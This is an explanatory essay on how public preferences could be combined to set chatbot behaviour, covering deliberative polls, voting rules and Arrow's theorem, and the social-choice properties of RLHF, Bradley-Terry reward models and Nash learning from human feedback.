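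Tessler and colleagues analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority's position. This is fairly reassuring evidence against a more obvious fear, that the machine would simply write down what the majority thinks.

### Does deliberation improve the answers?

A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, so it helps to look at what participants learned. Those in the 2023 forum became better informed, but many still lacked basic facts about the systems they were judging. Chang and colleagues asked them five factual questions before and after the forum. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 39.5 to 60 per cent. But the share of American participants who could say what kind of data language models learn from rose only from under 20 to 24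 per cent, even after the briefing and a weekend of discussion.

*Moderators may steer the discussion.* Using software to moderate removes the risk that a human moderator will reveal an opinion about AI glasses. But whoever writes the proposals and the briefing can still influence participants. That influence may even have grown, since 56.5 per cent of participants in the forum on glasses used a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing material. In the forum with six companies, outside groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the material for balance.

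According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's figures, participants became more positive about AI's impact in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. The rise ranged from 1 point in South Africa to nearly 12 in Turkey. People may have learned about benefits they hadn't known of. They may also have responded to a pleasant weekend arranged by an AI company. Chang and colleagues' comparison with the control group covers the policy proposals but not this question, so it can't separate the two explanations. Organisers could test for steering by giving some groups a briefing written by critics of the industry.

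*Confident speakers may dominate.* A speaking queue shares out time, but some participants may still be more persuasive than others. If one demographic group routinely persuaded the others, we would expect the gaps between them to narrow towards that group's view. This happened in Spain, where women moved towards men's more permissive view of chatbot romance and the gap shrank from about 19 points to 12. But in Brazil the gap between men and women on humanlike chatbots grew from 7 points to 14, and in Germany people under 25 moved further away from everyone else. These results don't suggest that men, or any age group, generally persuaded the others. They are only weak evidence about the effect of confidence, since a persuasive speaker can be of any age or gender. A direct test would check whether each small discussion group moved towards the opinions of the people who talked most.

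Discussion might also just strengthen whatever most people already thought. The results on glasses fit that theory, because most participants opposed always-on recording from the start. The Spanish results on humanlike chatbots don't fit it, because participants went from opposing them by 41 to 38 per cent before the forum to favouring them by 54 to 33 per cent afterwards.

*Deliberators may stop resembling the public.* This is partly the purpose of a deliberative poll, which tries to find out what people would think if they had time to learn and argue. But the rest of the public hasn't had that time, and they haven't accepted a conclusion just because they might have reached it. Simulated participants raise the same problem, although in a deliberative poll real people do at least go through the process.

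This hardly matters for the glasses, because a majority opposed always-on recording both before and after deliberation, but it matters a great deal when deliberation reverses the result. If a developer made its Spanish chatbot humanlike because of the second questionnaire, it would be relying on 414 people to overrule the view that they, and perhaps most of the country, had held a few days earlier. That could still be right if the arguments that changed their minds were good. The developer should publish those arguments alongside both sets of figures, then ask a new sample of Spaniards whether the arguments persuade them too.

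## Choosing a rule for combining the answers

People who have heard the same arguments may still rank the options differently. Combining their answers requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns everyone's rankings into one choice, one ranking or a set of probabilities. Different rules can produce different results from the same rankings.

### One set of rankings, three winners

Suppose 100 people rank the three possible defaults for the basic income question: decline to discuss it (A), summarise both sides (B) or argue for one side (C). Their preference profile, the full list of their rankings, looks like this:

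| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (decline) | B (summarise) | C (argue) |
| 35 | C (argue) | B (summarise) | A (decline) |
| 25 | B (summarise) | C (argue) | A (decline) |

Four common rules produce three different winners:

- *Plurality* counts only first choices. A wins with 40, against 35 for C and 25 for B.
- *A runoff* puts the two options with the most first choices to a second vote. B drops out, its 25 supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.
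- *The Borda count* gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. B scores 125 points, C 95 and A 80.
- *Head-to-head majorities* compare the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one.

A developer could therefore claim public support for any of the three behaviours without misreporting any answers. The claim for A would be the weakest, because 60 people rank it last. A wins under plurality only because the people who want some kind of answer split their first choices between B and C. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a similar example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries. In his example, Donald Trump wins with 40 per cent of the vote, although 60 per cent of voters prefer John Kasich to him, because Marco Rubio takes some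 of Kasich's votes.

B has the best claim here, but the rankings don't show how good a compromise it is. The 75 people who rank it second may find it nearly as good as their favourite or barely tolerable. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### When majorities go round in a circle

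Head-to-head majorities don't always produce a winner. Suppose the rankings are these instead:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A (decline) | B (summarise) | C (argue) |
| 33 | B (summarise) | C (argue) | A (decline) |
| 33 | C (argue) | A (decline) | B (summarise) |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. Each group's ranking in the table is rational. For example, the people in the bottom row want the chatbot to take a side, and would rather it kept quiet than treated both sides as equally reasonable. The participant in Stray and colleagues' study who rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers might have ranked the options this way.

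Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the group first chooses between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

The Borda count does give a result, with 101 points for A, 100 for B and 99 for C. But if one person in the top row swapped A and B, B would win by a point.

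### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no cleverer rule could solve the problem completely. Instead of testing rules one by one, he listed some conditions that a good rule might meet and asked which rules met them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form, which in plain words are:

- *Any rankings.* The rule must give a result whatever combination of rankings people submit.
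- *A consistent result.* The result must be a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity.* If everybody prefers A to B, the result must put A above B.
- *No dictator.* There must be nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The result between A and B must depend only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.

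With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Head-to-head majorities fail to give a consistent result, and plurality fails independence. Suppose the 35 people who favour C in the first profile now rank the options B, A, C. Their preference for B over A hasn't changed, but B now has 60 first choices and overtakes A.

One standard proof shows that the other four conditions concentrate power in smaller and smaller groups. A group is decisive if the result must rank one option above another whenever every member does, whatever other people think. The unanimity condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

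Take the cycle above, and suppose that the 67 people in the top two rows form a decisive group. They all prefer B to C, so the result must put B above C. There are now two possibilities for A and C:

1. The result puts A above C. Only the 34 people in the top row prefer A to C, so they have beaten the other 66.
2. The result doesn't put A above C. B is above C, so B must also be above A. Only the 33 people in the middle row prefer B to A, so they have beaten the other 67.

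Either way, part of the decisive group has overruled everyone else on one pair of options. By independence, this smaller group must win on that pair whenever everyone ranks those two options as they did here, wherever they rank the third.

The group that wins on one pair also wins on the others. Suppose the 34 people won on A over C, and they now rank the options A, C, B while everyone else puts C first. The result must have A above C, because the 34 win on that pair, and C above B, because everyone agrees. So it must have A above B, even if the other 66 people all prefer B to A. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes the 34 a decisive group. We can then split the 34 into two parts and repeat the argument until only one decisive person is left, who is a dictator.

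### What the theorem does not show

Arrow regarded the conditions in his theorem as value judgments, and a rule that breaks one of them may still be a good rule. Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, go too far when they take the theorem to mean that the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

The theorem also concerns how a rule behaves across all possible profiles. It doesn't show that any particular profile causes a problem, and the 40/35/25 profile has a clear Condorcet winner. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, complain that classical results of this kind typically address the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. A developer can check its own data for cycles.

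The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two options. For that case, Maskin cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and always responds in the right direction when someone changes their mind.

### Ways out

A developer doesn't need a rule that works for every possible profile if people disagree in a regular way. In the 40/35/25 profile, the behaviours lie on a line from saying least (A) to saying most (C), and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of people have preferences of this shape, majorities never cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option. An even number can produce ties, but there are none here. With the 100 people lined up by favourite, 40 are at A,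 25 at B and 35 at C, so the two people in the middle both favour B, and B beats A and C.

The cycle arises because the people who rank C, A, B put B, the middle option on the line, last. Deliberation may bring preferences closer to the regular shape, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that it sometimes does. But chatbot answers also vary in warmth, length and caution, so there may be no single line to put them on.

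*Richer information.* Arrow's framework allows people to submit only rankings. Suppose the people in the cycle also grade each behaviour:

| Number of people | A (decline) | B (summarise) | C (argue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 33 | Terrible | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 33 | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent |
| Median grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

B wins, and the comparison between A and B uses only their own grades, so the method satisfies a version of independence. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out the possibility of using grades. But grades work only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards differ enough, the grades give no more information than the rankings did, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

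*Lotteries.* A rule can also give each option a probability of being chosen. The simplest method is to draw one participant at random and adopt their favourite. This gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, but in the 40/35/25 profile it selects A 40 per cent of the time, although most people rank A last. The maximal lottery, a more careful method, always chooses B there because B is the Condorcet winner. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that language models already vary their answers. They suggest that varying the answer to a controversial question may even be fairer, since any one answer leaves something out.

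*Dropping independence.* This condition is less reasonable than it sounds, because the "irrelevant" alternatives can be relevant. Maskin thinks independence is valuable for preventing vote splitting but stricter than it needs to be for that purpose. In one of his examples, 45 people rank three options A, C, B and 55 rank them B, A, C. The Borda count gives A 145 points, B 110 and C 45. If the 45 move C to the bottom, B wins by 155 points to 145, although everyone's preference between A and B is unchanged.

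Maskin defends this result. Someone who ranks C between A and B probably sees a bigger gap between A and B than someone who ranks C last, so C's position is a clue to how strongly people feel about the choice between A and B. He lets the result between two options depend also on how many others each person ranks between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this relaxed condition and some mild ones that almost all familiar rules meet.

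Maskin's argument assumes that, before the vote, an observer has no reason to expect people to like any option more or less than the others. This assumption is less convincing when a developer or a language model writes the options. Suppose 60 people prefer a summary to an argument and 40 prefer the argument. The developer adds a slightly clumsier version of the argument, which everyone ranks just below the original. The original argument now wins with 140 Borda points to the summary's 120, because the copy sits between the argument and the summary in the 40 supporters' rankings and makes their preference look stronger. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbot answers are often nearly identical and that the Borda count handles duplicates badly. Maskin's result is a good reason to use the Borda count for a short list of distinct options, but not for a batch of machine-written answers.

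Loosening the demand for a consistent result is less promising. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a rule allows ties to be inconsistent but keeps Arrow's other conditions, it gives power to a group whose members can each veto a change.

### Is democratic alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot align one AI system with everybody by democratic means. His argument is roughly this:

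1. When several people rate a model's answers, the developer needs a voting rule to combine their ratings.
2. By Arrow's theorem, there is no unique rule for doing this that respects democratic norms.
3. By a theorem of Amartya Sen, no rule can respect unanimous preferences and also protect the private choices of more than one person.
4. So a model trained democratically will always violate some user's private ethical preferences, and universal alignment by this method is impossible.

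The second step doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule meets all five conditions, not that several equally good rules exist. Several defensible rules can disagree, but the 40/35/25 profile is enough to show that. Mishra's list of conditions also omits the requirement that a rule handle any rankings. Without that requirement the theorem is false, because majority rule can meet the other conditions when people's rankings differ in a regular way. His example of two rules that disagree also wrongly names a majority winner, since the rankings he gives form a cycle.

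Sen's theorem is a more serious difficulty. Mishra illustrates it with the question of whether a model should call a political party fascist, but that example doesn't produce the contradiction he describes. A version of Sen's own example does. Suppose a chatbot has a setting that allows erotic stories, and it can be on for nobody, only for Ann or only for Bob. Ann would most like it on for nobody, then for herself, then for Bob. Bob would most like it on for Ann, then for himself, then for nobody.

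If Ann decides about her own chatbot, "nobody" beats "only Ann", and if Bob decides about his, "only Bob" beats "nobody". But both prefer "only Ann" to "only Bob", so unanimity requires "only Ann" to beat "only Bob". The result is a cycle in which each option loses to another.

As in the earlier vote on erotic fiction, the problem comes from counting what people want for each other. If Ann and Bob each decide only for themselves, Ann leaves the setting off and Bob turns it on. Both would have preferred "only Ann", so this violates the unanimity condition, but that seems a small drawback if people can control their own settings. Mishra's conclusion therefore holds for a model that must treat everyone identically, but it is much weaker for one that users can adjust. It still has some force when a private preference concerns what other people's chatbots say about you, because you can't control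 that through your own settings.

Mishra recommends building models narrowly aligned with particular groups of users. This helps if the members of each group agree more than the public does, but Arrow's theorem still applies, even to a group of two. He makes a better point in a footnote, where he observes that a rule giving all the power to two people would satisfy the "no dictator" condition without being democratic.

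Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same theorem. They argue that rules based on rankings must give up some independence, and that many rules become available once they do. Developers can then use social choice theory to identify each rule's strengths and weaknesses. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) similarly treats impossibility results as trade-offs that developers should manage openly.

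In one training method that Conitzer and colleagues propose, a jury ranks several answers to the same prompt, a published rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. People could see the rule, but the method would take more work because several people would have to judge every prompt. A version that needs less human judging predicts a representative population's ratings from people's characteristics, but it has the same problems as simulated participants.

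Their reading of Arrow's theorem is the better one, but theory alone won't always determine a winner. In their example with 23 voters, the Borda count chooses C, a runoff chooses A, and ranked pairs chooses B. Ranked pairs keeps the largest head-to-head majorities and discards the smallest one in a cycle. All three rules have respectable defenders, so somebody still has to decide which properties matter most, and the public might want a say in that value judgment.

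Mishra's other recommendation, that developers disclose their voting rules, is sound because it depends only on the fact that different rules can give different results from the same answers. The developer should also announce the rule before collecting any answers, because anyone who has seen the 40/35/25 profile can pick the rule that gives the behaviour they want.

### Adding up benefits

A developer that knew how much each person would benefit from a response could use that information instead of rankings. Of three common welfare rules, the utilitarian rule adds up the benefits, the Nash rule multiplies them, and the worst-off rule uses only the benefit to the person who gets least.

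Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, since two people get 4 in total either way. The products differ, because 2 × 2 is 4 and 3 × 1 is only 3, so the Nash rule prefers the equal response. So does the worst-off rule, because 2 is better than 1. Changing the unequal response, in a population of 100, separates the three rules further:

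| Unequal response | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 50 people, 1 to 50 | Tie | Equal response | Equal response |
| 4 to 50 people, 1 to 50 | Unequal response | Tie | Equal response |
| 4 to 99 people, 1 to one person | Unequal response | Unequal response | Equal response |

The bottom row shows the main weakness of the worst-off rule, which lets one person's modest loss outweigh a large gain for 99 others. The sum has the opposite weakness, because small gains for enough other people can outweigh almost any loss to one person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise between the two by maximising total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. For example, if everyone starts at 2 and nobody may lose more than half a point, the limit rules out all three unequal responses. The method requires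 someone to set the limit, and it assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted total of known features of the system's behaviour.

All these rules need more than a number from each person, because they also depend on how one person's numbers relate to another's:

- *The sum* requires a point to mean the same amount of benefit for everybody. Suppose the people who gain from the 3-and-1 response simply use numbers twice as large. Their benefits become 4 and 6 instead of 2 and 3. For each pair of people, the equal response now totals 6 and the unequal one 7, so the tie disappears.
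- *The product* doesn't have this problem, because doubling one person's numbers doubles both products. But it needs a meaningful zero. If the people who lose had counted from a point ten lower, their benefits would be 12 and 11 instead of 2 and 1. The products would be 24 and 33, and the unequal response would win.
- *The worst-off rule* requires us to know who is worse off than whom, though not by how much.

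Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem unless the measurements are also comparable between people. Maskin adds a practical objection that we can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering them both, but no similar experiment shows how strong the preference is. Economists can test which gambles people accept, but that partly measures their attitude to risk.

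We compare how much different people would benefit when, for instance, we judge that a patient in severe pain needs a doctor more than one with a cold. A rough comparison is often good enough for large differences in health or money. It is much harder to justify for small differences in how much people like a chatbot's tone, so rankings or grades are safer there.

### Matching the rule to the decision

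No rule is best for every decision, but some fit certain kinds better than others:

| Kind of decision | Example | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Whether a chatbot may volunteer political opinions | Simple majority |
| A point on a scale | How many months to delay a release | The median answer |
| A few distinct options | Whether to decline, summarise or argue | The Condorcet winner, with a fallback in case of a cycle |
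| Many similar options | Machine-written answers to one prompt | Ranked pairs, which exact duplicates don't upset |
| Several places to fill | Ten principles for a behaviour document | A proportional rule for choosing several winners |
| Serious burdens on a few people | Accepting more medical errors in a minority language | The highest total, with a limit on anyone's loss |
| A question of fact | Which of two answers is more accurate | A majority of competent, independent judges |

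A simple majority vote is fair between the two options on the ballot, but whoever wrote the ballot may have left out the option most people wanted.

When people are choosing a point on a scale, the median of their answers is usually better than the average. Suppose 30 people want no delay to a release, 25 want six months and 45 want two years. The average is 12.3 months, which nobody asked for. The median is six months, which one majority prefers to no delay and a different majority prefers to two years. The median also gives people less reason to exaggerate.

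When the options are few and distinct, the fallback matters only if there is a cycle. In the 34/33/33 profile, ranked pairs would discard C's 66 to 34 victory over A, the narrowest of the three majorities, and A would win. The other two majorities are only one vote larger, so a developer that gets such a close result should treat it as a tie and consider letting users choose.

When a vote has to fill several places, a rule designed for one winner can shut out a minority. Suppose 60 people support one set of ten principles and 40 support a different set. If the ten principles with the most votes go into the document, the 60 people choose them all. A proportional rule would give them six and the others four, although someone would then have to check that the ten principles don't contradict each other.

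Giving people unequal weight is justified mainly for questions of fact. Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer might give more weight to experienced raters, or less to people who copy one another. Such weighting makes sense for checking a drug dose, but not for deciding whether a chatbot should argue for a basic income.

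## The voting rule hidden in preference training

Developers that train on pairwise comparisons usually pick a formula for turning comparisons into rewards, rather than a voting rule from a list like this one. The formula still amounts to a voting rule, even if no one intended it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every response a number, its reward, and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, the chance that a rater picks A is

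1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.72. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so training looks for the ones that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, called the loss:

ln(1 + e^(loser's reward − winner's reward))

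The penalty is 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal and 2.13 if the winner's is 2 lower. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty. When people really disagree, the fitted rewards can't be estimates of a shared standard, so they need another interpretation.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

To see what they mean, suppose that raters have compared every pair of responses equally often, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that each response can have any reward at all. The argument then takes four steps:

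1. Raise A's reward very slightly. Every comparison that A won now costs a little less, and every one that A lost costs a little more. The total loss changes in proportion to the wins that the model predicts for A minus the wins that A actually had.
2. When the total is at its lowest, no small change can reduce it, so this difference must be zero. Each response's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins.
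3. All the responses face the same opponents, if we credit each with half a win against itself. A response with a higher reward therefore has more predicted wins than one with a lower reward.
4. So the responses with more actual wins have the higher rewards, and a response's wins are its Borda score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equality in the second step in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and several people later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the Borda result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

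The Borda winner can lose a head-to-head vote. Suppose that 60 people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many people prefer each response to each of the others:

| Response | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 | 1.24 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 | 1.55 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 | 0 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest reward. The rewards predict that 58 per cent of people will pick B over A, when only 40 per cent do. They also predict that 78 per cent will pick A over C, when only 60 per cent do. The two errors cancel, so A's predicted percentages against B and C still add up to 120, the same as its actual ones.

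B may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last, and Maskin would take C's position in their rankings as a sign that they feel strongly. But a developer may pick B without knowing that doing so overrules a majority.

Further training can then make a response with a small lead in reward almost certain. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original model during this training. In the ideal case described by Halpern and colleagues, the training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(strength × reward), where the developer sets the strength. Suppose the original model produces A, B and C equally often. At a strength of 1, the trained model produces B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. At a strength of 10, it produces B 96 per cent of the time and A 4 per cent.

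Many developers replace the individual votes with the majority's choice before training, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that it becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A now gets the highest reward.

### Near-copies

The Borda count's weakness with duplicates carries over to reward models. If the example also includes a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below the original, A gains 100 points for beating the copy and B gains 40. The winner changes from B, which now has 180 points, to A, which has 220, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

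This example relies on everyone noticing that the copy is slightly worse. If people can't tell the difference and split evenly between A and its copies, B still leads by 180 to 170 with one copy. Two copies produce a tie, and a third puts A ahead by 270 to 260. B leads because everyone prefers it to C, so A wins whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the responses that raters see.

Language models tend to express a few basic answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of each answer raters see depends on the model that wrote them and on how the developer filtered them. A developer that wanted A to win could show raters more versions of it, and an outsider couldn't tell from the raters' instructions alone.

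The same problem could affect public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' choices between two anonymous answers. Chatbot Arena tests new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that its ranking may be very sensitive to which models it pairs.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies and propose a remedy:

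1. Turn each response into a point in space, using a program that puts similar texts close together.
2. Give each response a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response.
3. Multiply the loss from each comparison by the weights of the two responses.

In one of their examples, three responses are at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth is added very close to the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, hardly more than the third had alone, and the first two fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

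In the 60/40 case, the remedy would make A and its three indistinguishable copies share the weight that A had on its own. If A, B and C each started with a third of the weight, adding the copies leaves B's weighted win rate at 63 per cent and A's at 57. But if there is a single copy and everyone ranks it just below A, A still wins, with 65 per cent. The proof rules this case out by assuming that people's choices change smoothly as the text changes, so that raters split almost evenly between near-identical responses. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails if the small difference is, say, a wrong dose in a medical answer.

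Weighting also depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure might rate two answers on basic income as close because they differ only by the word "not", although they mean opposite things, or rate two wordings of the same answer as far apart. Halpern and colleagues conclude that weighting spares developers from finding duplicates but requires them to specify which responses count as close.

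Weighting also gives more influence to comparisons involving a strange response with no close neighbours, because that response represents a large share of the space. Procaccia and colleagues describe their method as approximating the result that the standard fit would give if the data covered every possible response. It isn't obvious that a developer should want this, because nobody would probably consider using most possible responses.

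### When everyone's preferred response gets a lower reward

The discussion so far has assumed that each response can have any reward. A real reward model extrapolates to unseen responses from features of the text, so changing one response's reward also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that such a model can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

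A simplified version of their example uses two features, detail and warmth. Sixty people want more of both and weigh them equally. Forty want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Raters compare responses P, Q and R, and the fitted model then scores a new response, S:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
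| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0.81 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.54 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| S | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.24 |

The 60 people rank the first three responses in the order P, Q, R, and the other 40 rank them in reverse. The loss is lowest when the three rewards are evenly spaced. The detail scores are also evenly spaced, so the best fit is a reward of 0.27 times the detail score, with no weight on warmth. Response S is a little warmer and a little less detailed than R, and all 100 people prefer it to R. But because the fitted reward depends only on detail, the reward model scores S below R.

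Nobody compared R with S in this example, but the proof shows that the failure can occur even when everyone compares them and prefers S. If S is similar enough to R, and P and Q also have near-copies, the difference in reward between R and S is tiny whatever weights the model uses. The unanimous votes for S therefore barely affect the total loss, and the more varied comparisons determine the weights.

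Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, argue that the failure matters more when a developer judges responses against a few written principles than when it uses a large group of raters, because three principles will all favor the same response much more often than 100 people will. If we treat each principle as a voter, a response could be more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower reward.

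Researchers have tried three kinds of repair, the first of which is a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this isn't enough in general, because the failure can still occur with polynomial formulas of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width if their parameters have suitable limits. But they design a different set of responses to make each size of model fail, so the proof doesn't show that a large reward model would fail on ordinary data.

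Another repair replaces the loss with an explicit voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one that Ge and colleagues proposed in 2024. The rule fills in a ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the remaining response with the best Copeland score, as long as some set of feature weights would produce the ranking so far. To guarantee that the ranking respects unanimous preferences, it never puts a response above another that everybody prefers. However, the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of responses, which is a serious drawback for a large dataset.

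Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. They prove that when a reward is a weighted sum of features, standard training respects unanimity under certain conditions. The main condition is that the comparisons vary the features evenly in every direction and by equal amounts. In the example, raters would have to compare many more responses that differ mainly in warmth. Even with such data, the result can go against majorities. This is probably the easiest repair for a developer to adopt, since it leaves the rest of the training unchanged, but real data will not vary the features that evenly.

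### How much benefit a method can lose

A reward model can respect unanimity and still lead a developer to choose a response that benefits people less than another would. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average reward from comparisons of this kind, even with only two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons, because the comparisons don't fully reveal how strongly people feel.

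*Distortion* measures how far a method can fall short of the best possible result. It is the highest average benefit a developer could have achieved divided by the average benefit its method achieves, calculated for whichever possible population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the highest possible average benefit for every population, while a distortion of 3 means some population would get only a third of the average benefit it could have had.

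Gölz and colleagues calculate the distortion of several training methods. They measure each person's benefit from a response on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. At a β of 4.6, someone picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time.

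Some loss of benefit is unavoidable when a developer sees only people's votes between pairs of answers. Suppose 19 people in 100 get a benefit of 1 from a specialised answer and nothing from any of 99 ordinary ones. The other 81 get a benefit of 0.1 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the specialised one. The 19 almost always choose the specialised answer, while the 81 choose an ordinary one over it only 61 per cent of the time, because the difference matters little to them. The specialised answer therefore ties with every ordinary one at about 50–50, and the ordinary ones tie with each other. The developer cannot identify the specialised answer from these votes, although its average benefit is 0.19, compared with 0.081 for each of the others. It will almost certainly choose an ordinary answer and lose more than half of the possible benefit.

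People's inconsistency helps here. If the 81 always chose the answer they preferred, they would outvote the 19 however little they stood to gain, and there would be no limit to the loss.

RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum, especially because training usually has to keep the chatbot close to the original model. Suppose most people love a response Z, but the original model almost never produces it, so training can only shift the chatbot between two others, X and Y:

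| Response | Benefit to each of 96 people | Benefit to each of 4 people | Average benefit | How often people pick it over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Y does slightly better than X against Z because Y's four enthusiasts nearly always pick it. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, perhaps because the developer uses a better model's answers as a benchmark, Y gets a higher reward than X. Training then pushes the chatbot towards Y, even though people would pick X over Y 69 per cent of the time and X benefits them nearly five times as much on average.

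### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Some methods avoid this mistake by comparing X with Y directly, using the head-to-head results instead of converting them into rewards.

The voting rule behind these methods is the maximal lottery, which assigns each option a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that if we draw one option from this lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second. In the 60/40 case, the maximal lottery always chooses A, the Condorcet winner.

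The lottery spreads probability across the options when majorities form a cycle. In the 34/33/33 profile, A (decline) beats B (summarise) by 34 votes, B beats C (argue) by 34, and C beats A by 32. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 0.34, B gets 0.32 and C gets 0.34.

We can check this against a rival that always chooses A. When the lottery draws B, it loses by 34 votes, and when it draws C, it wins by 32. Its average margin is −0.32 × 34 + 0.34 × 32, which is zero. Always choosing B or always choosing C does no better, so no mixture of the three can beat the lottery either.

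Under this rule, an option can become more likely to win after losing support. Suppose ten of the 34 people who rank A first move B above it. A now beats B by only 14 votes, which cuts C's share from 34 to 14. The probabilities become 0.425 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.175 for C. A's probability has risen because ten people ranked it lower, which would be hard to explain to them.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole chatbot. The developer trains the chatbot, usually by having it compete against versions of itself, until people prefer its responses to those of any rival version at least half the time. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone.) The possible rivals include the version with the highest average benefit. Because the trained chatbot wins at least half the time against that version too, and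 people's choices roughly follow their benefits, its average benefit can't fall too far below that version's.

Gölz and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee. At a β of 4.6, the bounds are:

| Method | If training can reach any response | If training must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially as β rises, and has no limit for some ways of pairing responses |
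| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

2.34 is also the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee if each person makes only one comparison. For large values of β, this lowest distortion is about β/2, while RLHF's is at least about β even when training can reach any response. In this analysis, the results for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

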